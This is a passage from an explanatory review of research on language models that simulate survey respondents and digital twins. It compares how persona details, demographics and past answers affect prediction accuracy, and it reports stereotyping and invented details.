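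Telling a stereotype from a sound inference also requires human data. Another check is to add a fact about Ruth to the prompt, such as that she disagrees with her church about divorce and contraception. Among real people who disagree with their church on these issues, churchgoing is probably a weaker guide to views on assisted dying, but a model that relied on the stereotype would hardly change its answer.

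Invented details are easier to recognise in conversation than in a survey with fixed options. The hospice appears nowhere in the prompt, and in another run Ruth's mother may be alive and well. A survey answer of A or B doesn't show whether the model invented a detail like this in producing it.

### One belief as a guide to others

*Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) tested whether one stated opinion could help a model predict a person's other opinions. It used a 2018 survey in which 564 Americans rated 64 statements on a six-point scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true". The statements covered subjects such as ghosts, miracles, gun control and taxes.

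An earlier factor analysis, a method for grouping questions whose answers rise and fall together, had sorted the statements into nine clusters. For example, people who believed that the living can talk to the dead also tended to believe in astrology, but belief in ghosts only weakly predicted views on gun control.

For each cluster, the researchers chose the statement most strongly linked to it and put the person's own rating of that statement in the prompt. The model then predicted the same person's ratings of the other statements, 55 in total. The error is the average distance between the predicted and real ratings, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero:

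| Information about the person | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 2.05 |
| Demographics | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.51 | 1.91 |
| Demographics and a belief from another cluster | 1.67 | 1.35 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| A belief from the same cluster | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| Demographics and a belief from the same cluster | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.29 | 1.60 |

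Demographics alone barely helped, even though they included the person's political leaning. The error fell somewhat in two models and rose slightly in the other two. Adding one belief from the same cluster lowered ChatGPT's error from 1.70 to 1.34, while adding a belief from another cluster lowered it only to 1.67. Both prompts contained one extra opinion, so the difference must have come from the opinion's topic.

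A model could also have lowered its error by copying the rating in the prompt, since ratings within a cluster tend to be similar. To rule this out, the researchers stated each belief twice, in its original form and reversed, so the prompt contained a "true" and a "false" with the same meaning. ChatGPT's error rose only to 1.41.

Nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's average gain came from two clusters of beliefs about the paranormal. Its error fell from 2.58 to 1.26 in the cluster about ghosts and from 2.28 to 1.27 in the one about psychic powers. In the cluster of partisan political statements, the error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34. By default, ChatGPT probably answers as a sceptic about ghosts, which makes it a poor match for the many people who believe in them. Stating one paranormal belief may have been enough to make it answer as a believer.

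Even when the prompt contained the person's rating of the statement in question, ChatGPT's error was 0.42 and Llama's was 1.06. Part of the error on unstated topics may therefore come from small models failing to use information in the prompt.

Chuang and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning. They trained ChatGPT to give people's ratings of the chosen statement in the ghost or partisan cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster. Fine-tuning gave errors similar to those from putting the belief in the prompt (1.29 versus 1.26 for ghosts, and 1.25 versus 1.34 for partisan statements). Training on a belief from a different cluster gave a much higher error for ghosts (2.31) and a somewhat higher one for partisan statements (1.35).

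The fine-tuned model learned from all the respondents together and could distinguish them only by their demographics. Some of its improvement may therefore have been a general shift towards believing in ghosts, with little knowledge of any one person. (Training a model on a single speaker's own words is a different method, which a later section covers.)

Beliefs have less of an advantage over demographics when they are not selected for their closeness to the question. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to predict the later opinions of 5,775 users of a debating website. On a score where guessing gets about 50, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with earlier opinions and 57.8 with both.

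Demographics accounted for most of the improvement on politics and religion, while earlier opinions helped more on sports, entertainment, cars and travel. In some categories, including music, models given only demographics did worse than models given no information. Ruth's age and churchgoing might therefore help a model predict her view on assisted dying but worsen its prediction of her taste in music.

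### Digital twins and new questions

Digital twins are usually built from far more information than one belief. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours over four sessions. The questions included personality tests, reasoning puzzles, economic games and 14 demographic items. The researchers withheld 88 questions from the twins, taken from classic experiments on biases in judgement and from a shopping task with 40 products. The participants answered these 88 questions again at least two weeks later, so the researchers could measure how often people give the same answer twice.

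For each question, they compared the twin's answer *t* with the person's answer *h*:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|t-h|}{\text{range of possible answers}}$$

If the person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Twins built with GPT-4.1 mini averaged 71.7%. People's second answers matched their first with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins reached 88% of the human level.

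That comparison overstates how well the twins did, because random answers were 59.2% accurate, which is already 72% of the human level. The twins closed 56% of the gap between random guessing and human consistency.

*Twin-2K-500* has become a common test for new methods. For example, *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that works out what the answer to each new question might depend on, then searches the person's other answers for evidence. The paper tests the system on new people and products, but only within the shopping task, so the results don't show whether it would work on other kinds of questions.

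A broader test came from Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy and luxury goods, and gave the same questions to their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The main results come from GPT-4.1:

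| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Most of the gain in accuracy over random answers came from the model itself, before it knew anything about the person. The hundreds of other answers added only 0.002 to the accuracy of the demographic twins, a difference that could easily be chance. They did raise the correlation, but only to about 0.2. (The correlation without a persona isn't zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

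These correlations compare people on the same question. An earlier study of twins built from two-hour interviews reported a much higher figure, but it compared each person's answers across different questions. That test is easier because even a model with no persona can predict that most people would rate a holiday above a visit to the dentist.

### High accuracy with low correlation

Accuracy depends on how close each answer is to the person's own. Correlation depends on whether the people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers. Suppose that four people rate their trust in nurses on a scale from 1 to 7, and that two different systems each produce a set of twins (all figures are invented):

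| | Real answer | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Accuracy | | 0.875 | 0.667 |
| Correlation | | 0 | 1 |

System A nearly always answers 5, and because most people trust nurses, it is never wrong by more than one point. But its answers don't show who trusts them more. System B ranks everyone correctly, although each answer is two points too low. System A is therefore the better choice for estimating the average level of trust, and System B for learning what distinguishes Carla from Ann.

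The twins in the 19 studies were more like System A. Their correlation of 0.197 means a twin's answer accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. If the answers followed a bell curve, ranking two randomly chosen people by their twins' answers would give the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

In real data, too, correlation can rise sharply while accuracy barely changes. On a question about feeling a lack of control, using the full persona instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues conclude that twins are somewhat better at ranking people than at reproducing each person's answers.

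Answers near the middle of the scale also produce low average errors in personality tests. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral people's social media posts and asked the models to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. The models did best with people who scored near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' answers often stayed near the centre, or the models did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other. The models did not consistently do better with the posts than without any text.

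When the prompt included the five trait scores, GPT-4 gave questionnaire answers consistent with them, most clearly for extraversion and neuroticism. It could therefore play an extravert when told to, which suggests that its main difficulty was recognising extraversion from the posts.

### How much a persona can predict

A low correlation may arise partly because the personal information given to the twins doesn't predict the answers well. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard prediction method based on decision trees, on people's actual answers to each new question. XGBoost used the same personal information as the twins, so its performance shows roughly how much that information can predict.

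XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on answers from 650 people. The twins had seen no human answers to the new questions, but their correlation matched that of XGBoost trained on about 180 people. By this standard they did fairly well, and most of the differences between people were hard to predict from their earlier answers. The twins' accuracy was less impressive, matching only that of XGBoost trained on about 75 people.

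Changing the model didn't solve the problem. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4.1 with the randomness turned off had the highest correlation of any version, at 0.232.

A German study, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), reported much higher figures. It used twins of 500 people, built from the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey with more than 900 answers per person in 2023 alone. On 183 withheld questions, Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, at 0.590.

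This is probably because the withheld questions came from the same survey as the persona. A question about someone's working hours may be new to the twin, but hundreds of answers about their job, family and household make the answer easier to predict. Participants in the 19 studies faced new subjects and experiments that had little to do with the original questionnaire. A twin's score on an unstated topic therefore depends heavily on how closely that topic relates to what the persona covers.

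### The Dutch panel

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households year after year. The researchers built personas from information collected before 2023 and compared the models' predictions with the same people's later answers. Each test used 500 respondents.

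They tried four persona designs. The simplest contained 34 background facts, such as age, income and household composition. Another added a GPT-5.4 summary of the person's past answers. The other two included that summary and some of the past answers that resembled the new questions, either in wording or in meaning. For a question about assisted dying, a search by meaning might find Ruth's earlier answers about religion or medical care.

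In the main test, the past answers came from one-off surveys and the new questions from the panel's regular surveys on subjects such as health, work, politics and personality. The table shows how often the model chose exactly the same option as the person:

| Persona | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.478 | – | – |
| Background facts | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.486 |
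| Background and summary | 0.521 | 0.528 | 0.497 |
| The same, plus past answers with similar wording | 0.529 | 0.536 | 0.510 |
| The same, plus past answers with similar meaning | 0.531 | 0.534 | 0.510 |

The best design improved GPT-5.4's results by only about 5 percentage points over using no persona, and more than half of that gain came from the background facts. Adding the most relevant past answers to the summary gained only about one point, much less than the single belief did in Chuang and colleagues' experiment. The one-off surveys may have contained few answers as closely related to the new questions as one belief about ghosts is to another.

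Exact matching is a strict test because "agree" counts as wrong if the person chose "strongly agree". The personas did much better at reproducing the overall distribution of answers. On a measure where 0 means two distributions are identical, GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers fell from 0.530 without a persona to 0.306 with the best persona.

Varied personas can make the distribution of a model's answers more realistic without improving its predictions for individuals. If 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, a model that always answers "yes" is right about 60% of them, but its distribution is badly wrong. A model that answers "yes" for a random 60% of people matches the distribution exactly but is right about only 52% of them, because it often assigns answers to the wrong people.

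The simulated distributions were closest to the human ones for family and household, politics and values, and religion and ethnicity, and furthest from them for personality and for social integration and leisure. Jia and colleagues suggest that models do better on subjects involving stable facts and values that a persona often contains, and worse on those that depend on personal experience and how people see themselves. By this pattern, a model would be more likely to predict Ruth's view on a religious question than whether she feels lonely at weekends.

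The accuracy of individual predictions depended most on how much people's answers varied. Models did best when most respondents agreed and the person usually gave common answers, and worst when opinions varied and the person's answers were rare. Questions with two options were also easier than those with many. Accuracy was similar for men and women and across age groups and household types.

The personas also did not preserve which people resemble one another. The researchers grouped respondents by the similarity of their answers, then grouped their simulated counterparts the same way. On a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance, most results were at or near 0, and the best was 0.133. Someone using simulated respondents to look for types of voter or customer would probably find types that don't exist.

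### Falling back on the default character

Small gains from a persona suggest that the model's default character still shapes many answers. Peng and colleagues tested this by measuring the average distance between sets of answers as a share of each scale. Answers from twins with full personas were closer to those of the model with no persona (0.175) than to those of the people they represented (0.252), and closest to those of twins with only demographic facts (0.132). The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

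The twins were therefore closer to the model without a persona than to their own human counterparts. However, people's second answers in *Twin-2K-500* differed from their first by about 0.18, so even an excellent twin would differ somewhat from the person. This makes the gap between 0.252 and 0.175 less striking, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different.

Peng and colleagues interpret the closeness to the demographic twins as stereotyping. The distances suggest that demographics drove much of the persona's effect, but they don't show whether demographics had more influence than they have among real people, as stereotyping would require.

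The direction of the errors is better evidence of a default character. Toubia and colleagues found several questions on which the twins were far more knowledgeable, cautious or trusting of medicine than the people they represented:

- When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8% of the twins correctly answered 54.
- In a guessing game, the twins always chose the strategy most likely to win, while people chose it about 30% of the time.
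- About 45% of people refused a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a disease with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the twins.
- About 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them.

Each persona included the person's answers to reasoning and number problems, which gave the model evidence of the mistakes that person makes, but it still answered like a well-informed assistant. The 19 later studies found similar differences. The twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more accepting of hiring by algorithm, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less.

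Knowledge of published research can also influence a model's answers. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known experiment on the tendency to keep whichever option is already selected, but none in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included the original result. An answer that looks like human behaviour may therefore come from a textbook description of that behaviour rather than from the persona.

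Default traits also appear in longer texts. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) gave personas to five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each persona was defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political position. The models answered surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and took part in chats. The researchers scored every output on all four characteristics, including the three that the persona didn't mention, using GPT-4o for everything except the surveys.

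They measured consistency with normalised entropy. If a fraction *P*(*x*) of the outputs has label *x*, and there are *k* possible labels, then:

$$E = -\frac{\sum_x P(x)\log P(x)}{\log k}$$

The score is 0 if every output has the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly divided. If nine out of ten outputs sound happy and one sounds sad, the score is 0.47. When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, the average score was 0.05 for happiness, 0.16 for personality and 0.74 for politics. The outputs therefore had a very consistent mood and personality, although the prompt specified neither. They were inconsistent on politics mainly because answers to questions such as what music someone likes rarely include political opinions.

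A trait that a persona shows every time could come from a default or a stereotype. Comparing personas helps distinguish the two, since a default should stay the same when the persona changes. In Qwen2.5 32B, whose results were representative of the five models, most personas were happy, agreeable, conscientious and open to new experiences unless the prompt or a stereotype suggested otherwise. The model even had difficulty playing characters that the prompt described as antagonistic or careless.

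Other traits changed with the persona. The economist was introverted, while characters with any other occupation were extraverted. Sad characters were less conscientious than happy ones, and characters on the economic right were less agreeable than those on the left. Reusens and colleagues call these differences stereotypes, but their study had no human data on the same characteristics to compare them with. Some of the differences could be sound inferences, at least in direction, because sad people, for example, may be more introverted on average.

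In chats, the models expressed assigned traits no more consistently than unassigned ones. If Ruth's prompt described her as pessimistic, she might still talk about music as cheerfully as any other character the model plays.

But models don't always return to the default when information is missing. When the masking experiment described earlier removed GPT-5-mini's strongest attributes, the model responded partly by relying more on those that remained.

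### Invented details

Some questions require details that neither the persona nor the default character supplies. If a neighbour asks Ruth what her kitchen looks like, the model has to make something up or avoid the question. The best measurements of such invented details come from assistants describing their users. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a user, usually an occupation and one or two hobbies, and asked them to write six kinds of text about that person.

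Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted 143,616 claims from these texts into four types. A grounded claim repeats one of the facts, and a reasonable claim follows from the facts in one common-sense step. A stereotype relies on what people associate with the user's group, and a fabrication has no basis in the facts. A human who labelled 400 of the claims agreed with Claude on 90%.

On average, 26% of the claims were grounded, about 32% were reasonable, 11% were stereotypes and 31% were fabrications. The models therefore invented details about three times as often as they used stereotypes. The unsupported share ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to 49% for Qwen3-8B, with GPT-5.5 at 39%. It also depended heavily on the task:

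| Task | Stereotypes | Fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 19.8% | 38.0% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Identify what stresses the user most | 9.1% | 30.7% |
| Plan a weekend | 10.2% | 28.5% |
| Write a dating profile | 4.5% | 24.0% |
| Choose a birthday gift | 8.8% | 18.3% |

A model can base a gift on a hobby the user has mentioned, but it can infer almost nothing about someone's furniture from three facts about their job and hobbies. When describing the home, models often relied on the occupation, for example by giving a software engineer a modern apartment. Letters of recommendation contained fewer stereotypes but more fabrications, because the format calls for specific achievements and the models invented them.

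The models seem able to identify what the facts support. When Sun and colleagues asked them to list everything they could infer about the user, Claude judged only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences to be wrong. Most of the invention therefore probably came from the task, since describing an unknown apartment more or less requires making things up.

Asking models to check their own text was a poor way to choose between them. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share for any model, but Claude classed 49% of them as unsupported, the highest share. Self-checks were more useful for finding which of a single model's texts had the most unsupported claims.

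These rates may not apply to a model playing a speaker. A false claim about a real user is an error, but a model playing a fictional Ruth can make up details about her kitchen without misdescribing a real one, and a good conversation may need those details. Invention is more harmful when the model simulates a real person, or when a researcher treats its explanation of a survey answer as evidence of why people think as they do.

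An invented detail can also last. In a small trial with two users, Sun and colleagues had the models keep a written profile through eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, although the instructions to keep earlier entries encouraged this. One profile still included an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. A model playing Ruth could keep an invented detail even without a stored profile, because a daughter it invents in its third reply stays in the conversation.

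## Whether a longer persona description helps

If a model invents a mother for Ruth because her prompt doesn't mention one, an obvious remedy is a longer prompt. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the simulation better, partly because there are two ways to lengthen a description, and they have different effects. A longer description can include more attributes, or it can describe the same ones in more words.

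### Detail and a recognisable personality

Bai and colleagues argue for detailed persona descriptions. Their 2025 study tested one model, DeepSeek-V3, on a 120-item questionnaire that measures the Big Five personality traits (neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness). They took basic facts such as age, education and occupation from US census data and had the model expand them into full profiles that covered lifestyle, personality, clothing and hairstyle.

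For five of these profiles they also made a bare version, such as "You are a 23-year-old woman." The model answered the questionnaire 300 times with each version. Bai and colleagues then pooled the results from two personas, had a clustering algorithm sort them into two groups without labels, and checked whether the groups matched the personas. A separation score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than chance:

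| Personas | Separation, bare | Separation, full | Distance between average results, bare | Distance between average results, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.954 | 1.000 | 2.71 | 3.85 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4.09 | 3.96 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 3.20 | 3.71 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.080 | 0.915 | 2.00 | 2.57 |
| 5 and 1 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 3.50 | 3.68 |

A longer description added little when two personas were already far enough apart, and most pairs were almost perfectly separable from the bare descriptions. The exception was personas 4 and 5, described only as a 23-year-old woman and a 21-year-old woman starting out in her career. Many real people come close to fitting both, so a good simulation of the bare descriptions should give overlapping results. The full profiles turned the personas into two particular women by adding details the model had made up.

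Full profiles also reduced the scatter in each persona's results by 9% to 27% on the study's measure. Some of this reduction is unsurprising, because the profiles described personality, which the questionnaire then measured. A very short description can also produce consistent answers by evoking a stereotype. One bare profile described a 33-year-old Black woman in a service job. The model reasoned that such work often requires empathy, reliability and resilience, and her conscientiousness scores were tightly clustered. Bai and colleagues conclude from this case that a profile's length is a poor guide to how detailed it is.

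They then compared simulated populations with real people. In human surveys, the average of each trait changes with age in a fairly consistent way. Bai and colleagues drew the same curves for four sets of 600 results and measured their distance from the human ones:

| Personas | All five traits | Neuroticism | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census facts expanded by the model | 70.25 | 32.23 | 21.05 |
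| The same, with an instruction to answer honestly | 63.45 | 26.50 | 24.39 |
| Characters written as if for a novel, in at least 2,000 words | 51.21 | 9.98 | 30.80 |
| Literary characters from Wikidata, an online database | 23.75 | 4.85 | 13.77 |

Bai and colleagues call this a scaling law, in which more detailed and realistic profiles produce a closer match. But the rows differ in more than detail. The instruction to answer honestly did not change the profiles. The literary characters came from human authors, and their profiles were not necessarily longer than the 2,000-word stories. Writing the personas as characters in a novel did add a lot of text, and it brought neuroticism much closer to the human curve but moved extraversion further away.

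A set of fictional characters could also match the human averages for each age even if the model portrayed every character badly. Bai and colleagues warn that when a model writes a profile and then answers as the person in it, its biases enter at both steps.

### Attributes that draw personas together

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues argue that adding attributes to personas makes the model's internal representations of them more alike. They call this persona manifold collapse, where the manifold is the region those representations occupy.

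They started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision style (such as analytical or risk-seeking) and a background. Each persona answered 72 open questions about advertising, websites and everyday life, such as which ad formats annoy them most. The researchers recorded the activations in the model's last layer for these answers and averaged them, which left one vector *v* for each persona. The persona distance is the average straight-line distance between the vectors of all *N* personas:

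$$\bar{d} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert v_i - v_j \rVert$$

| Attributes | Qwen 72B, base | Qwen 72B, trained | Llama 3.2 90B, base | Llama 3.2 90B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 9.13 | 14.38 | 8.23 | 14.19 |
| + education | 7.13 | 7.55 | 7.11 | 7.89 |
| + decision style | 6.89 | 6.33 | 6.78 | 7.17 |
| + background | 5.97 | 5.90 | 5.82 | 6.43 |

In the trained Qwen model, the distance fell by 59%. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 9.79 instead of 5.90 for the personas with a background, without explanation.) Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that later training amplifies the collapse, because the distance fell more steeply in the trained models. However, the base and trained versions of each model ended up at about the same distance. The fall was steeper mainly because training had pushed the simplest personas further apart, so the distance started out larger.

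The number of words was not the cause. When the researchers kept the attributes fixed and varied the text from 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distance in Qwen 72B ranged from 9.94 to 15.39 and was highest for the longest version.

If each attribute shifted the vector by a fixed amount regardless of the others, adding attributes should move personas further apart on average. The distance between them fell instead, which suggests that attributes weaken one another's effects. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in base models, a trait had far less effect in a long profile than alone.

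The wording of the attributes may have contributed too. Each attribute added a stock paragraph to the description, and some of these paragraphs overlap: those for a master's degree, a PhD and an analytical decision style all describe someone who weighs evidence carefully. This overlap may have made some of the more detailed personas more alike.

A small distance between two personas' average vectors doesn't have to mean that their answers are similar. Averaging over 72 questions cancels differences that point in opposite directions, so two personas could disagree on every question and still have nearly the same average vector.

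### Age and gender against customer profiles

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether richer personas predict behaviour better. A group of simulated people judged whether a company's social media post would get high or low engagement, and the researchers averaged their predictions. With personas that gave only an age and a gender, accuracy was 61.80%, averaged over fashion, airlines and technology. With detailed profiles of each brand's ideal customers, it was 52.66% when a model generated the profiles and 50.74% when they followed an expert definition. With no persona, it was 49.88%, about the same as guessing. In a similar test with marketing emails, accuracy was 70.00% with age and gender and 58.57% with the generated customer profiles.

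The customer profiles differed from the simple personas in more than length. One describes a semi-professional esports player in Helsinki who cares about her computer's cooling. Her views may help a company design a laptop, but many of the people who see the company's posts are unlike her. A group of personas that varies by age and gender may resemble the real audience more closely. In a separate test that kept the attributes fixed and changed only the number of words, accuracy ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% with no trend, and the best results came from descriptions of 15 and 1,570 tokens.

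A further test checked whether the pairs of human groups that disagreed most also disagreed most when models simulated them. The correlations between human and simulated disagreement were poor, ranging from −0.37, for GPT-4o's ratings of websites, to 0.30. However, the researchers had selected pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, which leaves less variation to correlate. The test also didn't compare short descriptions with long ones.

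### Simulated populations that become alike

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whole populations. They gave eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes ranging from age and income to hobbies and medical history, and had the models complete a 44-item personality questionnaire. They used the 2,058 people in *Twin-2K-500* as the comparison group. The researchers treated each set of 44 answers as a point in a 44-dimensional space and measured three properties of the resulting cloud.

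Coverage is the share of real people with at least one simulated person in their neighbourhood. Each neighbourhood extends just far enough to include a fixed number of the person's nearest human neighbours.

Uniformity compares two average distances: *a*, from a random location to the nearest simulated person, and *b*, from a simulated person to the nearest other one. The score is:

$$H = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

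A score near 0.5 indicates a natural scatter. If the simulated people form tight clumps, *b* is small and the score approaches 1.

Complexity is an estimate of how many independent dimensions the variation has, based on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with search distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours along a line and quadruples it on a flat surface.

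| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Gap between high and low trait levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 1.1 |

No model came close to the human values on all three measures. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-playing model, produced a varied and evenly spread population that almost entirely missed the region where real people are. CoSER-Llama-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on literary characters, which made its population narrower. It gave the middle answer 83.7% of the time, yet it gave the most varied answers of all the models when the task was to judge moral dilemmas. Raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely helped.

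The design explains part of the clumping. Five of the 26 attributes were the traits the questionnaire measured, each set to low, neutral or high. A model that followed these settings exactly and ignored everything else would produce at most 243 kinds of person, whereas real people can fall anywhere between the levels.

The last column of the table shows the gap between personas with high and low settings, divided by the typical spread within each group. Xiao and colleagues compare it with a rule of thumb under which a gap of 2 is "huge", but that threshold is too strict for groups defined by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4.1 on this scale. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap is unremarkable, but Qwen3-32B's is still more than three times too large. The models that ranked personas most faithfully by their assigned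 levels all had gaps above 6.

When the personas introduced themselves in free text, they stated their gender in 89% of cases, their country in 86%, their age in 30% and their social class in 23%. The keyword search behind these figures can't detect class implied by a job or a neighbourhood, and real people seldom state their class either. The study supports the claim that giving personas 26 attributes doesn't guarantee a realistic population. It can't show whether fewer attributes would work better, because every persona had 26.

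### Different measures of success

Both sides can be right about what they measure. Suppose a longer description makes Ruth answer "no" to assisted dying in every run. She would do better on Bai and colleagues' tests because her answers would be steadier and easier to tell from another persona's. But she would still be a bad simulation if only 55% of the real people who fit that description say no.

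The two studies come closest to contradicting each other on the distance between personas. Full profiles moved Bai and colleagues' personas further apart in four of five pairs, while extra attributes moved Bhattacharyya and colleagues' personas closer together. But one study measured distance between questionnaire scores and the other between activations. The full profiles also contained details written for one individual, whereas the added attributes gave every persona with a PhD the same paragraph. Testing both kinds of detail on one model and measuring both distances would show which of these differences matters.

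Some developers also add detail to personas to make generated text more varied. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, compared detailed personas from PersonaHub with versions cut to the first clause, so that a PR manager with particular expertise became just "a PR manager". Each persona answered 100 creative-writing prompts. One measure was the compression ratio, the replies' original size divided by their compressed size, which is higher for more repetitive text. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio was 2.36 with no persona, 2.30 with short personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 2.77 with no persona and 2.71 with either kind. Limiting Llama's replies to about the length of a human's, without any persona, lowered the ratio from 2.77 to 2.57. The ratio measures repetition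 in wording, so it doesn't show whether the personas expressed different ideas.

Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, measured the range of opinions instead. Seven models answered 100 open questions as the same 20 people, described at four levels of detail. One sentence giving an occupation produced most of the increase in range over no persona. Adding name, age, race, gender and location reduced the range in three models, and further facts such as income and religion had almost no effect. A life story of about 150 words widened the range slightly in all seven. Yao had no human answers for comparison, so a wider range was not necessarily more realistic.

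### Detail that bears on the question

Adding facts to a persona often fails to improve predictions of human answers when the facts aren't chosen for the question. Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from the US part of the World Values Survey. Personas with several attributes did not clearly improve the match with human answers overall, and often made it worse. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of online advertising, the average error was 24.9 with a basic persona, 26.1 after adding personality and the date and time, and 37.7 after adding occupation.

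Personas work better when researchers choose details that suit the question. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* tested six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on surveys from the United States and Germany, using five attributes per question. Attributes that survey data showed to be good predictors worked better than those the models picked. Personas also helped more on questions where people disagree, since on other questions the model's default answer often already matches the majority's. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a person's three past opinions closest to the question predicted their answer about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined.

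A long description can therefore help if it contains the few facts that matter. The same paper cites work in which two-hour interviews gave the best predictions, structured survey answers did about as well, and four demographic facts did much worse. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes that personas are valuable for the evidence they contain about behaviour, beyond any richness of the text. Jia and colleagues saw the clearest gains from personas that included retrieved past answers, although predictions for individuals remained limited. More information does not necessarily cure over-determination. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites an analysis of digital twins built from up to 500 answers each. A few profile variables still predicted the twins better than they predicted the real people.

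### Sentences that limit what the model infers

Each sentence in a description can also suggest things its writer didn't intend. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*. They took real people's answers to ten World Values Survey questions about values and had a language model turn each answer into a sentence. Models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 then answered 35 other survey questions in the role of people from ten countries.

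In one version, the sentences only had to lead the model to the person's original answer. In two others, they also had to keep the model from adding associations. For example, a sentence about opposing homosexuality should not imply conservative views in general, and one about having voted should not imply a strong interest in politics. These two versions predicted each country's average answers better than the first, and they did about equally well. It made no significant difference whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences.

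Hedging probably works here because the other sentences supply the information it removes. If a person is conservative in other ways, some of the remaining nine answers should reflect that. But with Ruth's short prompt, telling the model that her churchgoing implies nothing else about her could make it ignore a real correlation between churchgoing and views on assisted dying.

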